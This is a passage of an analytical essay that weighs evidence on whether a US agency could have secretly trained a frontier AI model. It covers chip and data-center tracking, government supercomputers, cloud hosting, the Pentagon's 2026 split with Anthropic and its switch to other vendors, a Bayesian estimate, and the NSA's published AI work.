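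A clean audit would not rule out a secret program. An auditor checks whether the records match the spending, so an agency could pass by correctly recording every chip in a classified data center. Since 2018, federal accounting rules have also let agencies change the public versions of their financial statements to protect classified information. They can move spending from one organization's statement to another's without telling readers.

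The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) is one good example of poor accounting hiding large sums from the people who were supposed to know about them. In 1994, senators complained that the NRO had not properly told them about the headquarters it was building in Virginia for about $300 million. The public had been told that the complex belonged to the defense contractor Rockwell. Over the next two years, investigators found that the NRO had also accumulated more than $2 billion in unspent funds, and that its own leaders had lost track of them.

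The money the NRO had accumulated would be worth about $4 billion today, nearly enough to pay for the computing behind one frontier model. The NRO had built it up over several years from programs that Congress had already approved, and could not have counted on finding as much again the following year.

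## Whether the computing power could be hidden

An agency that found the money would still need chips, a building and a lot of electricity. Researchers, investors and local journalists track all three, and their records can be checked for signs of a secret program.

### Who owns the chips

As recently as 2019, governments and universities owned most of the world's known AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study involving Epoch AI, lists about 500 machines that started up between 2019 and early 2025. The researchers found them through automated and manual web searches, company announcements and the TOP500, a voluntary ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. A machine qualified if it had chips suited to AI, stood on a single campus, and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI machine at the time. The researchers calculated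 each machine's performance by multiplying its number of chips by the manufacturer's advertised performance per chip.

By this measure, the public share fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025. The leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year, but the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold. In 2019 the top machine was Summit, at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, which had 27,648 chips and needed 13 megawatts of power. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts.

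The list covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. It included about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues think they covered government machines better than company ones, because governments tend to publicize theirs, so the true public-sector share may have been below 15%. But nobody would have publicized a secret machine, so its absence from the list is not evidence that it doesn't exist.

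A: Counting chips as they are sold partly avoids this problem, because Nvidia reports revenue from a chip whoever buys it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) combines company accounts with analysts' estimates to work out who owns the main types of AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the equivalent of about five million H100s, a quarter of the world total. Chinese customers had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

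### What the untraced chips could contain

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026), a paper about enforcing international AI agreements, used Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had found the facilities housing only about 15% of the total.

Most of the 4.5 million untraced chips probably have ordinary owners. About 1.1 million went to China, which leaves some 3.4 million with "other" owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the most important of these are probably smaller cloud companies. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of data centers, enough for very roughly half a million chips. The category also includes businesses that want their own hardware, projects backed by foreign governments, and research organizations such as the US national laboratories.

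Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. A training run on 100,000 chips would need about 3% of the chips in the "other" category, and estimates pieced together from earnings calls could easily be wrong by that much. The chip count therefore can't rule out a single secret run.

It is better evidence against a secret program that keeps up with a leading company. Matching OpenAI's research and training in 2026 would take about 1.5 gigawatts, by the estimate used for the budget comparison. At about two kilowatts for each of the newest chips, that is 750,000 chips, or more than a fifth of the "other" category. If an agency held that many, the smaller clouds and other known buyers would have to own far fewer chips than they appear to. An agency could not have a decisive lead in computing power, because even all 3.4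 million chips would be only a sixth of the world's stock.

However, these figures show who owns the chips, not who uses them. If an agency had rented 100,000 chips from Microsoft, Epoch AI would have counted them as Microsoft's, among the 15.7 million it traced.

### The traces a large site leaves

A large order for AI chips has to go through very few companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. The NSA ran a small chip factory at Fort Meade in the 1990s, but no government agency could make a modern AI chip in a factory like that. An agency would have to buy from the same suppliers as other customers, during a shortage. The employees who allocate supply at those companies would know about an order for 100,000 chips.

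The site would also need about 200 megawatts of power, as much as about 170,000 American households use. A power company normally has to plan for a customer that size years ahead and build a substation nearby. Grid operators sometimes announce large new loads, as one in the Midwest did in 2024.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find AI data centers. They start with news stories, company announcements and other databases, then check satellite images for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. When the researchers knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. The buildings they found matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

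The images also show roughly how much computing a site can do, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which visible cooling equipment has to remove. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Permits are often useful even without images. Because diesel generators pollute the air, local authorities usually require an application that lists their number and power. Some applications include blueprints and the owner's name.

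The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that images are valuable because they don't depend on what companies choose to publish. Images of a government site would be valuable for the same reason, especially if the usual local permits were missing.

On November 30, 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 sites whose computing equipment could draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts. Three days later it estimated that its database covered 46% of global AI computing capacity, though the true figure could be from 30% to 79%. The 46% is not directly comparable with the earlier 15%, which was a share of chips. If the database also covers about 46% of the electricity, about 18 gigawatts of AI equipment is at sites Epoch AI has not cataloged. A 200-megawatt site would be about 1% of that uncataloged equipment.

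Hiding a site would be harder than that suggests, because larger sites are more likely to attract attention. Epoch AI expects much of the capacity it misses to be in data centers of under 100 megawatts, which employ fewer people, leave fewer documents and look more like other buildings. A site that could train a frontier model in a reasonable time would be at least 200 megawatts. A 1.5-gigawatt site would be larger than the largest on Epoch AI's list, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which is 1,246 megawatts.

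The program would also have to keep adding computing capacity, because a hidden site that was big enough in 2024 would be small today. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest known site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Researchers can find a building without learning who uses the computers inside, which is the main weakness of these investigations. Epoch AI acknowledges that arrangements between cloud companies and their customers are often secret.

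### Government computers on the public record

The NSA's data center in Bluffdale, Utah, shows how much outsiders can learn about a building whose contents are top secret. Its construction plans specified an electrical capacity of 65 megawatts. In October 2013 the Wall Street Journal reported that electrical failures had destroyed equipment there and delayed the opening by a year. The following year, the Salt Lake Tribune won a dispute with the city over releasing the center's water records. The NSA has said little about what the machines do, but reporters have generally described the site as a place to store intercepted communications.

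The NSA planned a supercomputing center of about 60 megawatts at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. The Baltimore Sun reported in 2006 that the headquarters was running short of electricity. Both power figures are more than a decade old, and either site may have grown since. The agency also rents computers. Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced in 2021 that the NSA would pay it $2 billion over ten years for high-performance computing. At current prices for AI capacity, that would cover only about 15 megawatts.

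The Energy Department is far more open about its machines. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's nuclear weapons and simulates them on supercomputers, since the United States no longer tests them. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has 44,544 AMD chips and draws about 30 megawatts. Pilz and colleagues found that it was the largest known public-sector AI supercomputer in March 2025, with 22% of Colossus's performance. It has about 3% of Colossus 2's.

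NNSA (2025) announced in August 2025 that Venado, a much smaller supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's reasoning models. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3, which had been publicly available since April. OpenAI says researchers at Livermore and Sandia, the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, share the system. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, each about as fast as an H100 for AI work, which is plenty for answering scientists' questions but very few for training a frontier model.

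NNSA (2026) has announced two newer machines for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. At Oak Ridge, the Energy Department's Lux began operating in November as the first supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, the administration's program for AI in science (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports that Lux entered the TOP500 in 14th place. Lux is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal with AMD. By Epoch AI's estimate of server and network costs, $1 billion would buy less than 40 megawatts of computing capacity, so Lux must be well short of a frontier training site.

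The exception is Solstice. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes two machines for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois: Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Equinox, with 10,000. The department expected Equinox in 2026. Solstice is probably not running yet, since Lux was the first of the Genesis machines to start running.

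### A frontier run on each machine

Suppose a frontier run in late 2026 uses 100,000 Blackwell chips for six months. OpenAI used at least that many chips for Astra. A Blackwell chip does about two and a half times as much training work as an H100, so the run would need the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s. At 40% of their theoretical speed, that many H100s would do about 1.6 × 10²⁷ calculations in six months.

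That is roughly three times the total for Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI lists. But Grok 4 is more than a year old. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year, today's largest would be bigger than this example, so assuming a run of this size makes a secret program easier to hide. Lee estimates that the largest data center of December 2025 could have finished the example run in a little over three months.

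OpenAI's site in Abilene has 824 megawatts of power for the equivalent of about a million H100s, which works out to two kilowatts per Blackwell chip. At that rate, the run needs 200 megawatts.

The table shows how long each machine would take if it did nothing else. Nobody outside the NSA knows what chips the agency has, so the figures for its two sites assume that it replaced all the equipment there with Blackwell chips and used all the planned power to run them.

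| Site | AI chips | Power | Equivalent in H100s | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | 2,560 | about 2 MW | 2,560 | 49 years |
| Equinox (planned for 2026) | 10,000 | about 20 MW | 25,000 | 5 years |
| El Capitan | 44,544 | about 30 MW | 44,000 | 2.8 years |
| NSA, Fort Meade, refitted | 30,000 | 60 MW | 75,000 | 20 months |
| NSA, Utah, refitted | 32,500 | 65 MW | 81,000 | 18 months |
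| Solstice (announced) | 100,000 | about 200 MW | 250,000 | 6 months |
| Colossus 2, for comparison | not public | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1 month |

Solstice is the only government site that could finish the training run within nine months, which is about the longest run that Epoch AI thinks makes economic sense. The two NSA sites combined would take nearly ten months, and the agency would first have to move its intercepts and ordinary computing elsewhere.

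Those times also cover only the final run. If that run were again a quarter of the total computing, the whole effort would take about two years on Solstice. All six government sites in the table, including Solstice and the hypothetical NSA refits, total about 478,000 H100s. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Musk's company, the smallest of the five leading developers by this measure, was using 615,000.

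HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* gives a larger figure for Solstice and Equinox, a combined 2,200 exaflops, or 2.2 × 10²¹ calculations a second. That is 20 quadrillion a second for each chip, which a Blackwell can reach only with very low-precision arithmetic and favorable data. In the 8-bit arithmetic that Epoch AI thinks most frontier runs use, its top speed is about a quarter of that. Headlines about government supercomputers often use the larger kind of figure, and comparing it with an ordinary figure for a company's cluster makes the government machine look several times faster than it is.

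The known government machines therefore could not have trained a model at the late-2026 frontier. The remaining possibilities are a large site that nobody has noticed and a known site that people attribute to someone else.

### Whether a cloud company could host a secret run

Cloud companies have run classified computing for US intelligence agencies for more than a decade. Amazon won a $600 million contract from the CIA in 2013 and built a separate cloud for top-secret data. In 2020 the CIA chose Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle for a larger program that all the intelligence agencies could use. Amazon and Microsoft both run data centers for secret and top-secret work, but neither has published how much power those centers use or how many chips they contain.

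Some of these clouds run commercial models. In May 2024 Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had put GPT-4 on a top-secret network, where about 10,000 people could in theory use it. Serving a model to 10,000 people takes far less hardware than training a frontier model.

A cloud company could also host a run in its ordinary data centers. The example run would take about 5% of the computing power Google had at the end of 2025. It would need no new building, and neither the chip count nor satellite images would look unusual. This would be a much more plausible way for an agency to train a model without leaving physical evidence than building its own hidden site.

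But more people outside the government would have to know. Senior executives would have to approve the deal, because the company's own researchers and other customers would want the same chips. The engineers who assign computing capacity would see that a large block was unavailable for months. Accountants would have to record more than a billion dollars of revenue from it. The Securities Exchange Act does, however, let the government excuse a company from certain accounting rules to protect national security, and President Bush gave the director of national intelligence the power to do so in 2006.

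The company would also need staff to keep the machines running, since hardware failures often interrupt large training runs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, more than half of them caused by faults in the GPUs or their memory. At the same failure rate, 100,000 chips would have a problem about every half hour. Technicians could replace parts without knowing what the customer was training, but they would know that someone was using 100,000 chips at once. At least several dozen executives, engineers, accountants and technicians would probably know that the company had a very large government job, though fewer would know its purpose.

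American companies have kept that kind of secret before. AT&T helped the NSA collect internet and phone traffic under a program that began in 1985, and the public learned its code name, Fairview, only from Snowden's documents. But the secrecy was imperfect. In 2003, Mark Klein, an AT&T technician in San Francisco, noticed that the company was building a room that only a worker with NSA clearance could enter. Klein had not been let in on the secret, but he did maintenance nearby and worked out from the wiring that the room received a copy of the internet traffic passing through the building. He went public in 2006.

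A secret training run would be more awkward for the cloud company hosting it than tapping cables was for AT&T. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models, so they would be giving scarce chips to a project meant to outdo their own. They might agree for enough money or out of patriotism, but their leaders would then know that the government had a frontier program, and some of them would probably learn how good its model was.

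The physical evidence will become less useful over the next few years. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for the US government. It planned to start building in 2026 and to add almost 1.3 gigawatts across its top-secret, secret and unclassified government clouds, enough electricity for six runs like the one in the example. This capacity would have come too late for a model finished by December 2026. But once it is running, an agency could train a large model inside a publicly known classified cloud, and outsiders would have no way to tell the training from thousands of analysts querying existing models.

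## What the Pentagon's purchases and its break with Anthropic show

Many of an agency's purchases are public and give some idea of what it lacks, although it can hide a training run inside a cloud company's data center. In February 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, whose model it relied on most, a day before the United States went to war with Iran. If the Pentagon had an equally good model of its own, this would have been an obvious time to use it.

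### What the Pentagon bought

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon added Claude Gov in March 2025. The Pentagon got the models through contractors' platforms, mainly Palantir's. Anthropic needed a Top Secret facility clearance to support classified projects. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon granted the clearance only after vetting the company for 18 months.

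On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies would help develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. The office described its approach as "commercial-first" and said the awards would bring in the country's best frontier AI talent.

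The Pentagon's contracts with the four companies could cost at most $800 million in total. That is less than 4% of the roughly $23 billion it would cost to match a leading company's research and training for a year, by the estimate used for the budget comparison.

GenAI.mil opened that December with Google's Gemini, available to all of the department's roughly three million people but only for unclassified work, up to Impact Level 5. Of the four companies, only Anthropic had models in the Pentagon's classified workflows at the time, though intelligence agencies and Los Alamos already had OpenAI models on their own classified networks.

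The May 2026 agreements with eight companies covered Impact Levels 6 and 7. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, have their own frontier models. Nvidia and the startup Reflection develop open-weight models, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run large clouds. DefenseScoop could not determine how many of the eight already had permission to operate on classified networks, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions.

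| Date | What the Pentagon got | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Claude, through Palantir | Classified |
| March 2025 | Claude Gov, through contractors' platforms | Classified |
| July 2025 | Contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, up to $200 million each | Various |
| December 2025 | Gemini on GenAI.mil | Unclassified, up to Level 5 |
| February 2026 | Agreement to deploy OpenAI's models | Classified |
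| May 2026 | Agreements with eight companies | Classified, Levels 6 and 7 |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT Mil and Grok on GenAI.mil | Unclassified, up to Level 5 |

Every general-purpose model in the table comes from a company. That would be true under the customer view, but also if the Pentagon had a secret model that it kept from ordinary users. The break with Anthropic is more informative because it suddenly made buying a model much harder.

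### Michael's "whoa moment"

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Afterward, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic has called the question routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon saw it as a possible threat to their access.

*Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports Emil Michael's account of his reaction on the All-In podcast. He said he wondered what would happen if the software went down, or refused a request, during the next such operation and left troops at risk. He took the problem to Hegseth. Michael called it "a whoa moment for the whole leadership at the Pentagon", because they were so dependent on one provider "without another alternative".

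When Michael told this story in March, the Pentagon had just blacklisted Anthropic, so he had reason to make the company look dangerous. Some of the danger was imaginary, since Anthropic could not switch off a model it had already delivered. The California court also found that Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to how the department had used Claude.

But Michael could have criticized Anthropic without admitting that the Pentagon had no alternative. He would also be expected to know if it had one, because as under secretary for research and engineering he oversees much of the Pentagon's advanced research, including DARPA.

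The Pentagon's dependence also came up in the federal appeals court in Washington, where Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior in each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The military could therefore keep its existing copy of Claude, but it would need Anthropic for a better one.

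### Breaking with a supplier during a war

When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on February 27. According to an undisputed account of the meeting, he also said the department had many other vendors. Hinting that the government had its own model would have put more pressure on Amodei, but Hegseth could hardly have done so if the model was secret.

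President Trump announced the break a little over an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months. He also told the company to "be helpful during this phase out period" or face civil and criminal consequences. Hegseth then said that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the Pentagon moved to "a better and more patriotic service".

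Many civilian agencies dropped Claude within days. The Treasury Department no longer had it by the end of the following week, and the NNSA sent Anthropic stop-work orders. The Pentagon needed longer because Claude was embedded in systems its forces were using.

One of these was the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and choosing targets. Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post, reports that Claude was part of Maven during the Iran campaign, when the system suggested and ranked targets in real time. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets by mid-May. He did not say how much of this involved Claude.

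The Pentagon was therefore relying on a company in wartime while calling it a threat to national security. Anthropic pointed out the contradiction in court. Michael was also still negotiating. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The six-month period is only weak evidence that the Pentagon had no model of its own. Engineers would have needed time to connect a government model to Maven and test it, as they did with OpenAI's. Michael's email is somewhat stronger evidence, because he was still bargaining with a company that his department had just blacklisted. The most useful evidence is what eventually replaced Claude.

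### The replacements

OpenAI announced a deal for the Pentagon's classified network within hours of the break. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected the company's principles, which oppose domestic mass surveillance and favor human responsibility for the use of force. NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI soon had to amend the terms, and that Altman conceded the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Michael also brought xAI onto classified networks and was trying to get Google's models approved.

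Michael said at a defense conference in mid-March that the Pentagon had "already deployed OpenAI in the last few weeks" and that Gemini would be next. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* reports that he expected to meet the six-month deadline because the leading models were similar enough to swap without much disruption.

Unnamed insiders gave Axios's *Behind the Curtain* a different account. They said Claude was "vastly better for warfare" than its competitors, which might need months to come close, and that some government leaders privately wanted it back. Michael had an interest in playing down the loss, and the insiders may have wanted to revive the deal. But both he and the insiders compared Claude only with other companies' products. If those leaders had known of an equally good government model, they would have had less reason to want Claude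 back.

The move took longer than planned. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok much faster than either. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relayed an October 5 BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had planned to remove them by the end of August.

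Michael seems to have concluded that the Pentagon needs several suppliers. He told Vincent that depending on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because its developer might have fallen behind the frontier. He did not mention any government model that could serve as a backup.

The legal fight continues over Hegseth's decision to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The California court struck down one designation in August, but the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on September 25. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

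On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon could keep buying from Anthropic's competitors, because the California judge who ruled for the company also said the department was free to choose its own vendor.

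### Whether the Pentagon was developing its own models

In March 2026, some news reports said the Pentagon was developing its own models to replace Claude. If this were true, the purchases would be a temporary measure while the department trained those models.

The reports go back to an interview that Stanley gave to Bloomberg. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that officials were trying to "install a different large-language model", which suggests a model that already existed. The article also said that the department was working to "develop alternatives" to Anthropic's tools, and that phrase alone could easily suggest that it was training a model.

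Stanley's words also fit installation better. eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* quotes him as saying that the department was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs into the appropriate government-owned environments" and that engineering work on these large language models had begun. The government would own the environments, meaning the networks and computers, but would not need to own the models. Before soldiers could use a company's model there, engineers would have to get it through security reviews, connect it to the military's data and test it.

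Other journalists understood him this way. eWeek wrote that the Pentagon was looking at OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok, and heise online wrote in *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* that the alternatives probably included OpenAI's services on Amazon's cloud. Michael said in the same month that the department had already deployed OpenAI.

The later deployments mostly answer the question. OpenAI's models and Grok replaced Claude in Maven, the eight companies signed their agreements in May, and ChatGPT Mil and Grok joined GenAI.mil in August. The Pentagon's announcement, quoted by Vincent, described ChatGPT Mil as "a familiar commercial experience" "tailored to warfighter needs". Training a new model in time would also have been nearly impossible. A frontier training run alone takes an estimated three to nine months, and the Pentagon was trying to finish the whole replacement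 in six.

The armed forces do have some AI systems of their own. The Air Force introduced a chatbot called NIPRGPT in 2024 and the Army has one called CamoGPT, but both put a military interface on language models that others had trained. Project Maven, which began in 2017, did produce military models, but each did a narrow job, picking out objects in drone video.

Stanley testified in May about a plan that is closer to the secret-program view, although the plan is public. The Pentagon wants to build computing centers of 100 megawatts or more on federal land under the plan, called AI Arsenal. He said they would let the department "train the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data. The department would use centers of 10 megawatts or more to fine-tune models for particular regions, for example to understand local dialects in intercepted messages.

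This serious ambition makes the customer view less certain for the years ahead. But a 100-megawatt center would need about a year to do the 200-megawatt, six-month training run in the earlier example, and the frontier would have advanced by then. The department might build much larger centers, or have companies use them to train military versions of their own models. Stanley said the department was working with industry in the meantime to use existing computing capacity.

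In the same testimony, Stanley told lawmakers that the Pentagon should "leverage – not compete with" commercial innovation. He pointed out that frontier AI companies had raised more than $120 billion in 2025 and that private spending on AI infrastructure had passed $400 billion. He described training large models on classified data as something the new centers would make possible, not something the Pentagon was already doing. He did not rule out the existence of a secret model, however, and he may not know about every classified program.

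### Better tools at home

The models the Pentagon buys also seem less useful at work than their public versions are at home. In September, one official told Vincent that they paid for Claude themselves and could do in 20 minutes at home what would take four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil could not connect to other software, work inside an email inbox or build agents, and said it was important to "not oversell where we are in the AI journey".

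Another official, by contrast, used GenAI.mil for everything possible and refused to look at work that staff had not run through AI at least once. The complaint about agents is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's figures, since Stanley said in May that staff had deployed more than 60,000 agents on the platform. The official who complained may have meant agents that can act in other programs.

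Most of these complaints concern the software around the model, and GenAI.mil handles only unclassified work, so they reveal almost nothing about a small classified program.

### How far the purchases should change a reader's mind

The Pentagon kept using Claude in a war after blacklisting Anthropic, then moved the work to other companies' models without putting a comparable government model into general service. How strongly this counts as evidence against a secret model depends on what the Pentagon would have done if it had one.

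A secret model might be suitable for wide military use, or its owners might restrict access so tightly that they would not share it even when the Pentagon lost Claude.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the government has a secret equivalent of the companies' best models. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds that fit everything else the reader knows, 100 have such a model. Suppose also that the model is widely usable in 40 of those worlds and closely held in the other 60.

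If there is no secret model, the Pentagon's conduct is about what one would expect, so its estimated probability is 80%. The other 20% covers outcomes such as a last-minute deal with Anthropic. If a widely usable secret model existed, the same conduct would be very strange, so the estimate is 5%. If the secret model was closely held, most buyers would have acted as though it didn't exist, so the estimate is 70%. These numbers are guesses, but they make the reasoning easier to check.

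| Situation | Worlds before | Chance of this conduct | Worlds that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No secret equivalent | 900 | 80% | 720 |
| Secret model suitable for wide use | 40 | 5% | 2 |
| Closely held secret model | 60 | 70% | 42 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 764 |

A secret model exists in 44 of the 764 remaining worlds, so the reader's estimate should fall from 10% to just under 6%. The chance of a widely usable model falls by a much larger proportion, from 4% to about 0.3%.

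A reader who started at 50%, with the same split between the two kinds, should end at about 35%, nearly all of it the chance of a closely held model. Someone who strongly believes in a secret program can reasonably still think one fairly likely after seeing the Pentagon's purchases, but should mostly give up the idea that the military has a secret model for general use.

The 5% is the easiest number to dispute, since the Pentagon might have accepted months of trouble to protect such a valuable secret. But raising it to 25% still leaves the first reader below 7%, because the closely held model accounts for most of the remaining probability either way.

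Hegseth gave up the only frontier model in the Pentagon's classified workflows on the eve of a war, but OpenAI announced its agreement to replace it the same night, and he kept Claude available for six months. The break could suggest that he had a secret model, since having one would have made the decision less reckless, but these public arrangements weaken that inference.

Michael's "whoa moment" adds little evidence against undisclosed capability for a reader who has already taken into account that he and other officials say the companies are ahead. Giving it full weight would count the same evidence twice.

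### A program the buyers don't know about

The best reply from someone who believes in a secret program is that the Pentagon's buyers would not have known about it. Neither the staff who negotiated with OpenAI nor the soldiers using Maven would have needed to know what a separate program was doing.

The reply is weaker for the people at the top. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, supervised the Manhattan Project, so a Pentagon program that Hegseth didn't know about would be more secret in this respect than the atomic bomb. He might not know about one at the CIA or the Energy Department, which he doesn't run. He could also have known about a secret model and said nothing while his deputies looked for a replacement, but then Michael would have been wrong that the whole leadership was alarmed.

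One could also reply that the model exists but is too secret to use in open operations. British commanders faced a similar problem during the Second World War. They often needed a cover story before acting on decoded German messages, so they sometimes sent a plane for the enemy to see and blame. An AI model would be easier to hide from an enemy, who sees the strike but not the software that helped choose the target. Hiding it from the military's own people would be harder, since Maven has more than 50,000 users.

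The raid in Venezuela avoids that difficulty because it was a small, secret operation. Few people could have known about it in advance, and the government had strong reason to give them its best tools. Yet press reports that Anthropic put into the court record linked Claude to the operation. This is some evidence that the government had no better secret model for planning raids, though Claude may have done only minor work while another system did the rest.

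A model built only for code-breaking or hacking foreign networks might not have helped with either the raid or the targeting in Iran. Its owners could have kept it to themselves throughout the dispute without affecting the Pentagon's purchases. The NSA is the agency most likely to have such a model, but it began using Anthropic's Mythos while the Pentagon was removing Claude.

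## What is known of the NSA's own AI work

If an American agency had secretly trained a model for code-breaking or hacking, it would most likely be the NSA. It does both kinds of work, and people often describe it as the country's largest employer of mathematicians. It also once had computers far more powerful than any a company could buy. In 1962 IBM delivered Harvest, a machine designed for the NSA's code-breakers. By the agency's own evaluation, Harvest was 50 to 200 times as powerful as the best commercial computer, depending on the task.

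A fiftyfold lead in computing power is out of reach today. Fifty times the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest data center on Epoch AI's list, would equal that of about 74 million H100s, more than three times the total for all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025.

Mathematicians working for the agency also made an early contribution to machine learning. In the 1960s Leonard Baum and his colleagues, at a research center in Princeton that served the NSA, worked out how to train hidden Markov models. People use these models to infer a hidden sequence, such as the words someone spoke, from the observable data it produced, such as the sound on a phone line. Baum's group published the method, and most speech recognition relied on it for decades, until neural networks replaced it in the early 2010s.

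The agency's other major asset is its data, which includes foreign communications and signals from radars and weapons. It has long collected more than its analysts can read. "Volume has always been a problem," David Imbordino, the head of its cybersecurity directorate, said in September 2026, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. The mathematicians and the data would help the agency if it wanted to train a frontier model, but it would still need the chips.

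### The agency's own account

In July 2024 General Timothy Haugh, then director of the NSA, said that more than 7,000 of its analysts had begun using generative AI tools over the previous year. Defense One's *More than 7,000 NSA analysts are using generative AI tools, director says* reports that he also counted over 170 AI projects. He said about ten of these, which the article does not identify, were essential to national security and the rest were chances to experiment. The figures are more than two years old and give little indication of any one project's size, since an "AI project" could be a program that sorts email or a model that cost $100 million to train.

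*AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), in the agency's research journal, The Next Wave, describes several projects that NSA researchers carried out with outsiders. With the Georgia Tech Research Institute, they built a prototype that uses language models to process reports about hackers. With Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Johns Hopkins University, they developed a way to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Another group worked on retrieval-augmented generation for intelligence analysts, who need to know which document each statement in a summary came from. At a summer workshop in 2024, more than 40 specialists worked toward a "daily report" that software would write for each analyst.

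This research is about how to apply language models and check what they produce, and does not involve training a very large one.

In the same issue, Tahira Mammen, Bradford Kline and Benjamin Wall write about the AI Security Center, which the NSA set up in late 2023 to protect AI in national security systems and the defense industry. They say the agency created it because of the latest "revolution" in AI, which they credit to commercially developed models. They attribute the companies' success to massive amounts of data and parallel computing power. A footnote lists three earlier revolutions: practical deep learning in 2012, networks that made convincing fake photographs in 2014, and programs that learned to play games in 2016. Researchers at universities and companies published the work behind all three.

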